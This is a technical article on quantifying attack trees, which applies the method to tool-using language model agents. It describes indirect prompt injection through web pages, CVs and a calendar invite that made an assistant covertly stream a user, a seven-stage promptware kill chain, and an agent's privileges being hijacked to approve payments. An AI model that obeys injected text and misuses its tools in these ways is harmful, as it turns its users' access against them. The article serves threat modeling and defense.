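# Attack trees for tool-using language model agents and what they can quantify

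## What attack trees are and what a tool-using agent exposes

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to attack a system. The root, at the top, is the attacker's goal, and the branches below break it into the steps that would achieve it. Security analysts have drawn attack trees for industrial control systems, voting systems and vehicle communications. An attack-defense tree also shows countermeasures. Either kind can include numbers, such as a step's cost to the attacker or its probability of success.

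Language model agents are a newer target. They carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program, a web browser or a payment system, within the permissions their owners have given them. The first question is whether attack trees can organize the security testing of agents, so that testers see what they have tried and what they have missed. The second is whether the numbers on the trees are good enough to decide which defenses to buy. The answers can differ, because a tree can be a good list of attacks without having any numbers on it.

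### Where the notation comes from

The idea came from safety engineering, which uses fault trees to trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Weiss adapted the method to security in 1991 as the "threat logic tree", using the example of an attacker gaining administrator privileges on a Unix system, and Amoroso took it up again in 1994. This history comes from *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of the field as of 2012. The survey's earliest source for the name "attack tree" is a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. One of those colleagues, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, popularized it in a magazine article a year later.

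Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses opening a safe as its main example. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. The paper first marks each step at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible, which leaves cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination as the only possible attacks. It then replaces the marks with dollar costs. It also mentions probability of success as a value that could be assigned to each step, but doesn't work through an example.

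In a patent application filed in December 1996, before the article appeared, Schneier described using attack trees to calculate the cost, time or probability of an attack and to allocate a security budget.

In the safe example, a countermeasure appears only as a changed number on a step. Several researchers later added defenses to the tree itself. The most relevant version here is the attack-defense tree, which Kordy, Mauw and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2010 and published in *Foundations of Attack–Defense Trees* (2011). By 2012 there were more than 30 related methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also included attack trees in its risk management "toolbox", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

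### How to read one

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) gives a small example tree that contains nearly all the parts. Its root is an attack on a server.

```
Attack on the server                              [OR]
|-- Insider attack                                [AND]
|   |-- Internal connection
|   `-- A colleague's user credentials
|-- Outsider attack
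|   `.. countermeasure: properly configured firewall
`-- Stealing the server
```

The root has an OR gate, so the attacker needs only one of its three children: the insider attack, the outsider attack or the theft. The insider attack has an AND gate, so the insider needs both a connection to the internal network and valid credentials. The insider takes a colleague's credentials to avoid being caught easily. Leaves are steps that the analyst does not break down further. They should be small enough for someone to understand and assign a value to. A value attached to a leaf is called an annotation.

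The firewall is a countermeasure node, which belongs to the defender. It sits below the outsider attack, which is still a leaf because it isn't split into smaller attack steps. Countermeasures can have weaknesses too, so a way around the firewall would go below it as a new attack node, and a defense against that would go one level lower. The analyst can keep adding levels for as long as they are useful.

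Suppose every attack step is feasible and the firewall works. That closes the outsider branch, but the attacker can still reach the root through the insider or by carrying the machine away. Kordy and colleagues evaluate this case with ones and zeros, and the attacker wins. The result is trivial on a tree this size, but on a tree with hundreds of leaves, an open branch beside a well-defended one is much easier to overlook.

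A plain AND doesn't fix the order of its children, so the insider may get the credentials before or after the network connection. When only one order works, analysts use a sequential AND, which requires all the children in that order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave this gate, which was already popular, its first formal foundation. Order matters a good deal with agents because an attacker has to plant malicious text before the agent reads it, and the agent has to read it before it can misuse a tool on the attacker's behalf.

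### What makes an agent open to attack

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model with tools, external data sources, a memory, a planning process and privileges on other systems. An attacker can make use of each part. For example, a web search brings in text that a stranger wrote, and tools can send instructions back to the model as well as carry out its commands. The agencies give their strongest warning about privileges, which they say directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

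The characteristic attack is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why it works. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as one on a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Developers can train a model to give priority to the real instructions, or mark outside text as data, and these measures make a successful injection less likely. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever reduce the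 chance to zero.

Injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the malicious text into the agent. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a job applicant's CV with a hidden line asking for an interview. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the indirect case the attacker is whoever supplies the content, and the user is a bystander or the victim. A direct attacker needs access to the agent, while a single poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it.

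The marks in the safe example were "possible" and "impossible". An analyst who believes David C can never write "impossible" on a leaf that consists of injecting text into a model, so the useful question is how often the injection works.

Testers try to find out by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The six agencies recommend red teaming an agent in a sandbox before it goes into production. They also want developers to derive test scenarios from a threat model, an organized account of who might attack and how, and to repeat the tests with different tools and degrees of autonomy. An attack tree is one form of threat model.

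Such testing usually produces an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal under stated conditions. Chhabra and colleagues cite one study in which attacks adapted to the defenses had a success rate of 50% against eight defenses for indirect injection. They also cite a finding that 94.4% of state-of-the-art agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. This second figure is a share of agents, so it doesn't give the probability that a single attempt will succeed. A success rate also depends on whether the testers counted an attack as successful when the model started to follow the injected text or only when, for example, money left the account.

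### Why harm usually takes several steps

Hostile text in an agent's context can do damage only if the model acts on it and the agent has a tool that can do the damage. An attack tree joins these two conditions with an AND node. If an agent can only read public pages and summarize them for its user, an injection may spoil the summary, but it cannot make the agent pay an invoice.

MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques lists the second condition as *AI Agent Tool Invocation*. An attacker who has gained influence over an agent uses its tools, including some that ordinary users cannot reach directly. Security engineers have long known this pattern as the confused deputy, in which someone with few rights tricks a trusted program into using its greater rights. David C derives a rule of thumb from it, which is to assume that the impact of an injection equals the worst that an attacker could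 do with direct access to the same tools.

The six agencies give a hypothetical case. A company lets an agent handle procurement and, to avoid friction, grants it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered risky, and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity. The break-in can do this much damage because of the permissions the company set once, at deployment.

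Real attacks often take more than two steps. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide them into seven stages: injection, overcoming the model's trained refusals, exploring what the agent can reach, persisting in its memory or data, receiving further commands from outside, spreading to other systems or users, and the final harmful action. They sorted 36 studies and incidents by the number of stages involved. At least 21 involved four or more stages, according to the abstract, and the counts in the table add up to 22. None involved more than five.

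| Period | Cases | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 15 |

The researchers picked prominent cases, mostly demonstrations, so the proportions don't show how often such attacks happen. An attack also doesn't need a long chain of stages. Three of the 36 cases needed only two, and Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. For example, a mail assistant that routinely forwards messages has no trained refusal to forward them that an attacker would need to overcome.

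Schneier also co-wrote that paper. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an essay he wrote with the same colleagues, draws the practical conclusion that defenders should assume the injection will succeed and should break the chain at a later point, for instance by restricting what the agent may do. In one of its examples, the attack came through a calendar invitation. The victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, and the assistant then opened a video call and covertly streamed the victim. If the assistant had not been able to launch the video application, the same injection would have produced no video.

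The AND gate supports this advice, since blocking any one child blocks the whole branch. But a kill chain shows only one path to the goal. A defender needs a tree, which shows several paths together, to notice that the attacker can reach the same goal through another tool, much as the thief in the server example bypasses the firewall.

### Checklist, ranking aid, calculator

People put attack trees to three uses, and most disagreements about whether the method "works" turn on which one they have in mind.

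An attack tree can serve as a checklist without any numbers. Testers try each leaf and can see which branches remain untested. Each goal needs its own tree, so leaking a customer's data and making an unauthorized payment would be two trees, perhaps with some steps in common. Listing the attacks also reveals assumptions. Schneier observes, for example, that the security of PGP, an email encryption program, might depend on nobody having bribed its programmers. A missing branch ruins the checklist. Schneier concedes that one can always forget an attack, and he recommends passing the tree to someone else to add to, then repeating the process, possibly for months.

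A ranking aid puts the attacks in order, so that testers know where to begin and defenders know what to fix first. Its values can be rough, as long as they can be compared. For example, PGP users worried about whether to choose a 1024-bit or 2048-bit key, when an attacker could far more easily install a program that records what the victim types. That comparison doesn't require a dollar figure. Levels such as low, medium and high are enough if they put the attacks in the right order, though they are least reliable when two attacks have similar values.

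When an attack tree is used as a calculator, someone compares the figure it produces with a budget. In the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. Suppose the owner pays the person who knows the combination a better salary, and the bribe rises to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because another attack, presumably hiring thugs, is now the cheapest. The raise therefore adds $60,000 to the bribe's leaf but only $40,000 to the root. A ranking would be enough to show that the thugs come next, but calculating how much protection the raise adds requires accurate figures. Schneier made up the figures in this example, and adds that in the real world one would have to research how a countermeasure changes a node's value.

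The question also has to be exact. Kordy and colleagues explain that "What are the costs?" has no answer on an attack-defense tree until someone specifies whether the costs are the attacker's or the defender's, and whether the lowest, highest or average is wanted. After that the arithmetic is easy. *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) presents free software in which the analyst enters values for the basic steps and the program computes everything above them, for trees of a few thousand nodes. The program starts from worst-case defaults such as infinite cost, so a leaf the analyst forgot to fill in will never come out as the cheapest attack.

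Calculating probabilities in an attack tree requires more assumptions than calculating costs. According to the survey by Kordy and colleagues, the simple method of working upward from the leaves requires, for example, that all the leaves be independent. This is hard to justify for an agent, since one poisoned document may enable attack steps in several branches at once.

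## How values on the leaves become a value for the whole attack

How an analyst combines the values on the leaves depends on both the gate and the quantity. If an attack needs two steps, their costs add up, but the skill required is only that of the harder step, because an attacker who can manage that step can manage the easier one too.

An attribute domain consists of a set of values and the rules for combining them at OR gates and AND gates. For the attacker's lowest cost, the values are amounts of money, the OR rule takes the smallest of the child nodes' values, and the AND rule adds them.

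### Working from the bottom up

The analyst first gives every leaf a value. Once all of a gate's children have values, the analyst applies the gate's rule to them to get the gate's value, and continues upward until the root has one. The analyst visits each node once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list the rules for the common quantities:

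| Quantity | At OR | At AND | Neutral at OR | Neutral at AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | minimum | sum | ∞ | 0 |
| Shortest time, one step after another | minimum | sum | ∞ | 0 |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum | ∞ | 0 |
| Lowest skill needed | minimum | maximum | ∞ | 0 |
| Probability of the most likely attack | maximum | product | 0 | 1 |

A neutral value leaves another value unchanged when the rule combines the two. The neutral value at OR suits a step that the attacker cannot take. For example, an infinite cost does not lower the minimum at an OR, and it makes any AND that requires the step infinitely expensive. The neutral value at AND suits a step that is free for the attacker, with a cost of 0, or certain to succeed, with a probability of 1. Confusing the two neutral values is a serious mistake because an impossible step entered at a cost of 0 is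 treated as free.

The procedure never lists the possible attacks, so it isn't obvious that it finds the cheapest one. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define the correct value separately, using minimal attacks. A minimal attack is a set of leaves that reaches the root and would fail if the attacker left any of them out. Their definition applies the AND rule within each minimal attack and the OR rule across all of them. For costs, that means adding up the leaf costs in each attack and taking the lowest total. The number of minimal attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, so it is useful to have a procedure that doesn't list them.

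Mauw and Oostdijk proved in 2005 that the shortcut gives the same answer if no two gates share a step and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For costs, distributing means that a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c). The analyst gets the same total whether they add the cost of a step that both alternatives require before or after choosing the cheaper alternative.

All five rows of the table pass this test. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example that fails, the cost of defending against all attacks, which adds at OR and takes the minimum at AND. Suppose an attack needs step a and either step b or step c, and that blocking these steps costs 3, 2 and 2 respectively. The bottom-up calculation gives min(3, 2 + 2) = 3, but adding the costs of blocking each attack separately gives min(3, 2) + min(3, 2) = 4. The 3 is arguably more useful, since blocking step a once stops both attacks.

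### The server with numbers on it

Take the server tree again, with invented values for its four attack steps:

| Leaf | Cost ($) | Hours | Skill (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal connection | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| A colleague's user credentials | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| Stealing the server | 500 | 6 | 2 |
| Outsider attack | 80 | 20 | 4 |

The insider attack is an AND node, so it costs 100 + 50 = 150. Without the firewall, the outsider attack is the cheapest, and the root costs min(150, 80, 500) = 80. A firewall that always works makes the outsider attack impossible, which raises that attack's cost to infinity and the root's cost to min(150, ∞, 500) = 150. So the firewall adds only $70 to the cost of attacking the server, even though it blocks the outsider attack completely.

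Kordy and colleagues get the same effect by pruning the tree before any calculation. They remove each branch in which the player in question cannot succeed, so nobody has to invent a cost for an outsider attack that the firewall stops.

With the firewall in place, the attack with the lowest value differs between columns. The theft requires skill level 2 and takes 6 hours. The insider attack requires skill level 3 and takes 8 hours if its two steps are done in sequence, or 5 hours if they are done at the same time. In the 5-hour case, the root values are $150, 5 hours and skill level 2, but no single attack has all three. The cost and time come from the insider attack, and the skill level comes from the theft.

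Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues avoid this mix-up by letting each node carry a set of combined values, such as a Pareto front of cost against time, instead of a single number. They show that the same procedure still works. The procedure can also return the several cheapest attacks, or carry a lower and an upper bound for each leaf. For example, if the credentials cost between $20 and $450, the insider attack costs between $120 and $550, and the root costs between $120 and $500 because the theft costs $500. Two runs are enough to find these bounds, one with all the low values and one with all the high ones, because making a step more expensive never makes the whole attack cheaper.

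### Whose cost, and which one

In this tree, the cost of the attack can have at least three values, even when it includes only the attacker's spending. With the firewall working, the lowest cost is $150, the highest is $500 and the average of the two remaining branches is $325. The tree can't give the defender's cost of protecting the server because it has no countermeasure against the insider or the thief, and pruning from the defender's side therefore deletes the entire tree.

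Kordy and colleagues want a question to specify the player, the quantity, and whether to find the lowest, highest or average value. They also want it to specify whether the player carries out the steps in sequence or in parallel, and whether the player can use the same tool twice. One of their examples is the attacker's lowest cost when the attacker can't use any tool twice.

From case studies and earlier papers, they sort quantitative questions into three classes, which differ in how a countermeasure enters the calculation:

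- **One player's quantities**, such as cost, time and skill. The other player's spending never enters the sum. A countermeasure matters only because it blocks a branch or forces the attacker to do something more.
- **Quantities that settle both players' answers at once**, such as feasibility and probability. An attack with a 20% chance of success leaves the defender with 80%, so a countermeasure enters as one minus its own probability of working.
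- **An outsider's quantities**, such as energy use or network traffic. Here the two players' actions add up.

In the energy example, the outsider attack and the firewall each use 20 kilowatt-hours. Their combined 40 kilowatt-hours is the highest total in the tree, but it comes from the branch that pruning removes when calculating the attacker's cost.

### Two meanings of "the probability of an attack"

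The last row of the table gives the probability of the single most likely attack, but people often want the probability that at least one attack succeeds. Kordy and colleagues calculate this for the server tree by giving every leaf, including the firewall, a probability of 0.4 and assuming that the leaves are independent.

The insider needs two steps to succeed, so that branch has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The theft has 0.4. The outsider has to succeed while the firewall fails, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the most likely attack, the root takes the maximum, 0.4. For at least one success, it takes one minus the probability that all three fail:

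1 − (0.84 × 0.6 × 0.76) ≈ 0.617

Whether a defense appears to help can depend on which of the two measures is used. Removing the firewall raises the outsider's probability from 0.24 to 0.4. The probability of the most likely attack stays at 0.4, so the firewall appears worthless if that is the only measure. But the probability of at least one success rises to 0.698, which means the firewall was helping a little.

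The maximum probability among alternative branches suits an attacker who knows the odds and gets one try. The probability that at least one branch succeeds suits an attacker who tries everything, or several attackers who each try something different. This second figure also depends on how thorough the analyst was. With ten independent branches that each have a probability of 0.1, the maximum is 0.1, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.65. An analyst who thinks of more attacks will report a higher number for the same system, so two such figures are comparable only if the trees are similarly detailed.

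Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one success isn't an attribute domain under their definition, which requires the AND rule to distribute over the OR rule. Kordy and colleagues don't require this, so they do count the probability as one. The bottom-up procedure still calculates it correctly if the leaves are independent and no step serves two branches.

### When one step serves two branches

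*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door. A forged badge for $100 would open both. The intruder could also distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80.

The bottom-up procedure picks the cheaper option at each barrier, $30 and $80, and returns $110. But the intruder can forge one badge for $100 and use it at both barriers. The procedure misses this attack because it counts the full price of the badge at each barrier, where another option is cheaper.

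In other trees, the procedure finds the right attack but counts its cost twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a tree of the same shape in which the shared step costs 2 and the alternatives cost 3 and 4. The procedure picks the shared step on both sides because it is cheaper, and returns 4 instead of 2.

With probabilities, the shared step's value is squared. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to open a customer file and email it out, and has planted one document to bring about both:

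```
Customer data leaves the company                       [AND]
|-- Agent opens the file                               [AND]
|   |-- Model follows the planted document
|   `-- Agent has permission to read the file
`-- Agent emails the file out                          [AND]
    |-- Model follows the planted document (same step)
    `-- Agent has permission to send email
```

Suppose the model follows the document with probability 0.2 and the agent has both permissions, so the two permission leaves have probability 1. The attack succeeds whenever the model follows the document, so its probability is also 0.2. The bottom-up procedure counts this event twice, multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 to get 0.04, a fifth of the true probability.

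The error can also be an overestimate. If either the reading or the emailing is enough for the attacker, the root is an OR and the probability is still 0.2. The rule for at least one success gives 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36, because it counts one document as two independent chances.

Counting a leaf twice is sometimes correct. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat $110 and $100 as answers to different questions, and $110 would be correct if a guard confiscated the badge at the turnstile. With an agent, the analyst has to know whether both actions happen in the same session. If they happen in separate sessions and the agent keeps no memory between them, the model has to follow the document twice, and 0.04 may be the better estimate. The diagram has to show which case applies, because a tree with one shared leaf and a tree with two copies of it give different results.

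Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up procedure remains correct with shared steps for skill and for time when steps run in parallel. Counting the same skill requirement twice, for example, does not raise the skill an attack needs, since the maximum of 3 and 3 is 3. The proof requires that repeating a value has no effect under either rule, and that adding an unnecessary step to an attack never improves the result. This favors using attack trees for ranking. An analyst who rates steps as low, medium or high in difficulty, and rates an attack by its hardest step, can ignore sharing, but an analyst who multiplies probabilities has to account for it.

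### Counting each step once

The usual remedy is a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the leaves in a fixed order. Each question is whether the attacker takes a particular step, and every path ends in success or failure. For the intruder, it looks like this:

```
Forge a badge ($100)?
|-- yes: inside
`-- no: Distract the guard ($30)?
    |-- no: stopped
    `-- yes: Follow an employee ($80)?
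        |-- no: stopped
        `-- yes: inside
```

Each "yes" on a path adds the price of that step to the path's total, and each "no" adds nothing. No path contains the same question twice, so no step is counted twice. The cheapest attack is therefore the path from the top to "inside" with the lowest total. Two paths reach "inside", one at $100 and the other at $110, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

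A computer can work backward from the ends instead of following every route separately. To find the lowest price, it gives "inside" the value 0, which is neutral for AND, and "stopped" the value ∞, which is neutral for OR. At each question, it adds the price of the step to the "yes" value and keeps the smaller of that sum and the "no" value. To find the probability of at least one success, it instead starts with 1 for "inside" and 0 for "stopped". At each question, it multiplies the "yes" value by the step's probability and the "no" value by one minus that probability, then adds the results. For the planted document, this gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

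This handles a single step that appears in several places, but not two different steps whose outcomes are related, such as two differently worded injections against the same model. If the model resists the first, it may well resist the second. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's formula for the probability that a system fails assumes that the leaves are independent, and so does the calculation with the diagram.

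Upper and lower bounds also work as leaf values. Some analysts prefer fuzzy numbers, which grade each possible value by how plausible it is, but *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) reports that the decision diagram method does not work for them when branches share steps.

### How hard the calculation gets

Sharing steps makes the problem much harder in principle. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard on a tree with shared steps, even if it has only AND and OR gates. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formulas are ANDs of ORs in which the same variables recur, and an attack tree with shared steps can have the same shape.

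Decision diagrams have this problem too, because in the worst case their size grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Their size also depends on the order of the questions. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but there are workable rules of thumb.

In practice the diagrams tend to stay small. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) analyzes a 50-node tree of attacks and accidental failures for an oil pipeline. Its diagram had 66 nodes, and the analysis took 80 milliseconds. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) tested 125 randomly generated fault trees with shared parts, averaging 239 nodes, and the calculation generally took less than three seconds per tree. None of these is a pure attack tree, but the logic of the gates is the same. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for a tree that people draw by hand.

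An analyst can often split a larger tree. If a part of the tree connects to the rest only through that part's top node, the analyst can calculate the part's value separately and replace the part with a single leaf. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that this leaves the result unchanged. In the agent example, planting the document and getting the agent to retrieve it could form such a part. The analyst would calculate its value once, however many branches depend on it.

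### Order and sharing together

A sequential AND needs a third rule in the attribute domain. For the shortest attack time, a sequential AND adds the times of its steps, an AND whose steps can overlap takes the longest of those times, and an OR takes the shortest. On a tree without shared steps, the bottom-up procedure is as fast with the third rule as without it, provided that the three rules satisfy the required distributive laws.

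Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues illustrate the difficult combination of shared steps and ordered steps with a pickpocket. The pickpocket can succeed by walking next to the victim and having fast fingers, in any order, or by walking next to the victim and then having a traffic accident distract them. Both ways include the walk, but only the second requires an order. If the walk takes 15, the fingers 3 and the accident 1, the first way takes max(15, 3) = 15 and the second takes 15 + 1 = 16, so the minimum time is 15.

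Two attacks are easy to list by hand, but the number of possible orders grows very quickly on a large tree, and an ordinary decision diagram cannot record order. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) named this case as an open problem, and the 2022 paper left it open. The correct answer is well defined, and listing every possible attack would eventually find it, but an efficient algorithm that works for all the usual quantities is missing.

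Researchers have solved parts of the problem. In *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021), Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga find the shortest attack time by turning the tree into linear constraints for a standard optimization program. Other methods cover cost or probability with general-purpose techniques, which often take far more computation than the problem should need. *QuADTool* (2024) presents software that accepts trees with both features and can export them to model checkers, which are programs that explore every state a system can reach.

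The more general theories do not yet cover ordered trees. *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024) leaves them to future work. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg expect their framework to extend to them but don't work this out, and they say that efficient general algorithms need more research. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general solution.

Attacks on agents seem to fall under the open case, since they involve both ordered steps and shared ones. But many calculations can ignore the order. A set of steps has the same total cost and needs the same skill whether or not the order is fixed, so for such quantities Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues replace each sequential AND with a plain one and use the decision diagram. An analyst should first check that the orders don't contradict each other. If one required branch needs a before b and another needs b before a,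 the attack is impossible, but the simplified tree would still assign it a cost. The open problem matters more for questions about timing, such as the probability that an attack succeeds before someone notices it.

### What the proofs cover

The theorems guarantee correct arithmetic for a given tree and given leaf values. Neither they nor a better algorithm can show that the tree is complete or that the values are right. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method that infers the attack trees, so that an analyst doesn't have to draw them. The leaves still need likelihoods, and one of the paper's examples simply assumes a 1% probability that a harmful input occurs. Checking such a number requires real-world evidence.

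Suppose a cleaner would carry the server out of the building for $60, but nobody thought to draw that branch. The procedure still returns $150, and the proof that $150 is correct for this tree still holds.

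## Choosing defenses under a budget

A defender can usually choose among several countermeasures, and each combination leaves the attacker with a different cheapest attack. To pick a combination, the defender has to compare what each one costs with how much the attacker would then have to spend.

### How a countermeasure enters the calculation

A countermeasure connects to the step it protects through an inhibition gate. The gate succeeds if the protected step succeeds and the countermeasure fails. Here is the server tree with two more defenses, a way around one of them, and made-up prices for everything:

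```
Attack on the server                                  [OR]
|-- Insider attack                                    [AND]
|   |-- Internal connection ($100)
|   `-- A colleague's user credentials ($50)
|       `.. defense: hardware login key ($200)
|           `.. attack: steal the colleague's key ($130)
|-- Outsider attack ($80)
|   `.. defense: firewall ($300)
`-- Stealing the server ($500)
    `.. defense: locked room ($400)
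```

Each dotted line is an inhibition gate. The hardware key makes the colleague's password useless on its own, but the insider can steal the key as well.

A defense vector is a list of ones and zeros that records which defenses the defender has bought. An attack vector records which steps the attacker takes in the same way. The structure function takes both vectors and returns 1 if the attack reaches the root and 0 if it doesn't. It starts from the values at the leaves and works upward, taking the largest value at an OR gate and the smallest at an AND gate. At an inhibition gate, it multiplies the value of the protected step by one minus the value of the countermeasure.

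Suppose the defender has bought the key and the firewall, and the insider has an internal connection and the password. The key has value 1, so the credentials equal 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the insider attack fails. If the insider also steals the key, its value falls to 0, the credentials equal 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and the attack succeeds at a cost of 100 + 50 + 130 = $280.

Costs affect which attack the attacker chooses: given a defense vector, the attacker picks the cheapest attack vector for which the structure function returns 1. The function does not include costs.

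### Eight packages for one server

Three defenses make eight possible packages:

| Defenses bought | Spending | Cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 |
| Key | $200 | $80 |
| Firewall | $300 | $150 |
| Locked room | $400 | $80 |
| Key and firewall | $500 | $280 |
| Key and locked room | $600 | $80 |
| Firewall and locked room | $700 | $150 |
| All three | $900 | $280 |

Only three of these packages are worth considering: no defenses, the firewall alone, and the firewall with the key. For every other package, the defender can get the same protection for less. These three form the Pareto front, where the defender can't raise the attacker's cost without spending more.

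A defender with $400 should buy the firewall and keep the other $100. Raising the cost of an attack above $200 takes $500. We can't tell from the tree whether $200 is the right threshold, because that depends on what the server is worth to an attacker.

The hardware key adds nothing when the defender buys it alone, since the outsider still gets in for $80, but it adds $130 once the firewall is in place. No single value for the key is right in both cases, which is a problem for methods that give each defense a fixed value. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, collects the mitigations on the top attack paths and solves a knapsack problem, finding the subset with the highest total value that fits the budget. This works if the defenses help independently of one another.

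The defender's and attacker's values can also be of different kinds, each with its own attribute domain. For example, the defender's values may be in dollars while the attacker's are the skill levels from the earlier server example. The theft needs only level 2, so neither the firewall nor the key raises the skill required for the easiest attack. The locked room raises it to 3, so it is now the first defense to buy, although it was never worth its price when the attacker's value was money.

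### Finding the front without listing every package

Thirty defenses can be combined into more than a billion packages, so listing every package soon becomes impractical. If no step or defense appears twice in the tree, the analyst can again work from the bottom up, keeping a list of pairs at each node instead of a single number. Each pair gives an amount the defender might spend below that node and the amount the attacker would then have to pay.

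The credentials have two pairs, (0, 50) without the key and (200, 180) with it. Adding the internal connection gives (0, 150) and (200, 280) for the insider attack. The outsider attack has (0, 80) and (300, ∞). At the OR above them, the analyst combines every pair from one list with every pair from the other, adding the defender's amounts and keeping the smaller of the attacker's:

(0, 80), (200, 80), (300, 150), (500, 280)

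The second pair costs more than the first and protects no better, so the analyst deletes it before going on. The theft's pairs then produce three more combinations that include the locked room, and the analyst deletes those too. Deleting pairs early keeps the lists short on many trees, but in the worst case no pair can be deleted and the lists grow exponentially.

A single defense can block several branches of the tree. If a company withdraws an agent's permission to send email, it closes every branch that ends with the agent emailing something out. The company makes that decision once, but the bottom-up procedure would count its cost in each branch. A binary decision diagram counts it once, as it does for shared attack steps, provided that all the questions about defenses come before any about attacks. Otherwise, the defender would be choosing defenses after seeing the attack. Attack questions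 work as before. At a defense question, the calculation keeps both lists, adds the defense's cost to every pair on the "yes" side, and deletes the pairs that are no longer worth considering.

### Other goals for the same budget

The cost of the cheapest remaining attack is only one measure of protection. Early methods used financial indexes. In the defense trees that Kordy and colleagues describe in their survey, countermeasures attach only to leaves, and the analyst calculates a return on investment for the defender and a return on attack for the attacker. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a later notation, attack-countermeasure trees, allows defenses anywhere in the tree, and its developers search for the set of defenses with the best return.

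Kordy and Wideł (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, let the defender choose between three goals: leaving as few attacks open as possible, keeping the worst impact of any open attack low, or making the cheapest open attack as expensive as possible. Their program extracts the possible attacks from the tree and matches each one with the smallest sets of defenses that stop it. An integer linear programming solver then selects a set of defenses that fits the budget.

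In their example, Eve wants the password to Bob's Windows account, and Bob has a budget of 50 minutes of study time. Learning to choose a password that resists cracking would take him 60 minutes. He could learn to encrypt his disk with a password in 20 minutes or with a key file in 30. A 25-minute security course would teach him not to type passwords while someone is watching. The program recommends password encryption and the course, which take 45 minutes in total and stop all four attacks in the calculation. If the course took 45 minutes, Bob would do better to learn both kinds of encryption, which would stop three of the four attacks.

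But Eve can also guess the password. The tree includes that attack but no countermeasure for it, and the calculation considers only attacks that some defense can stop. Bob can therefore follow the best plan, which stops all four attacks considered, and still lose his password. The omission also matters when the goal is to make attacks expensive, because the program may report a high minimum cost while a cheap attack that no defense can stop remains open. A front calculated from the whole tree would include the guess.

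Fila and Widel (2020) address the same problem in *Exploiting attack–defense trees to find an optimal set of countermeasures*. According to a 2023 review, *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems*, their approach combines attack-defense trees with integer programming in an open-source tool called OSEAD. The user supplies the tree, the budget and the cost of each action.

### An electricity company with three budgets

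Fila and Wideł give a larger example in *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*. The attacker is an engineering student who wants his electricity meter to record less than he uses, and the defender is a small local power company. The 68-node tree extends an attack tree from industry. The student can reprogram the meter himself through its optical port, persuade or force a technician to do it, or get a job with the company.

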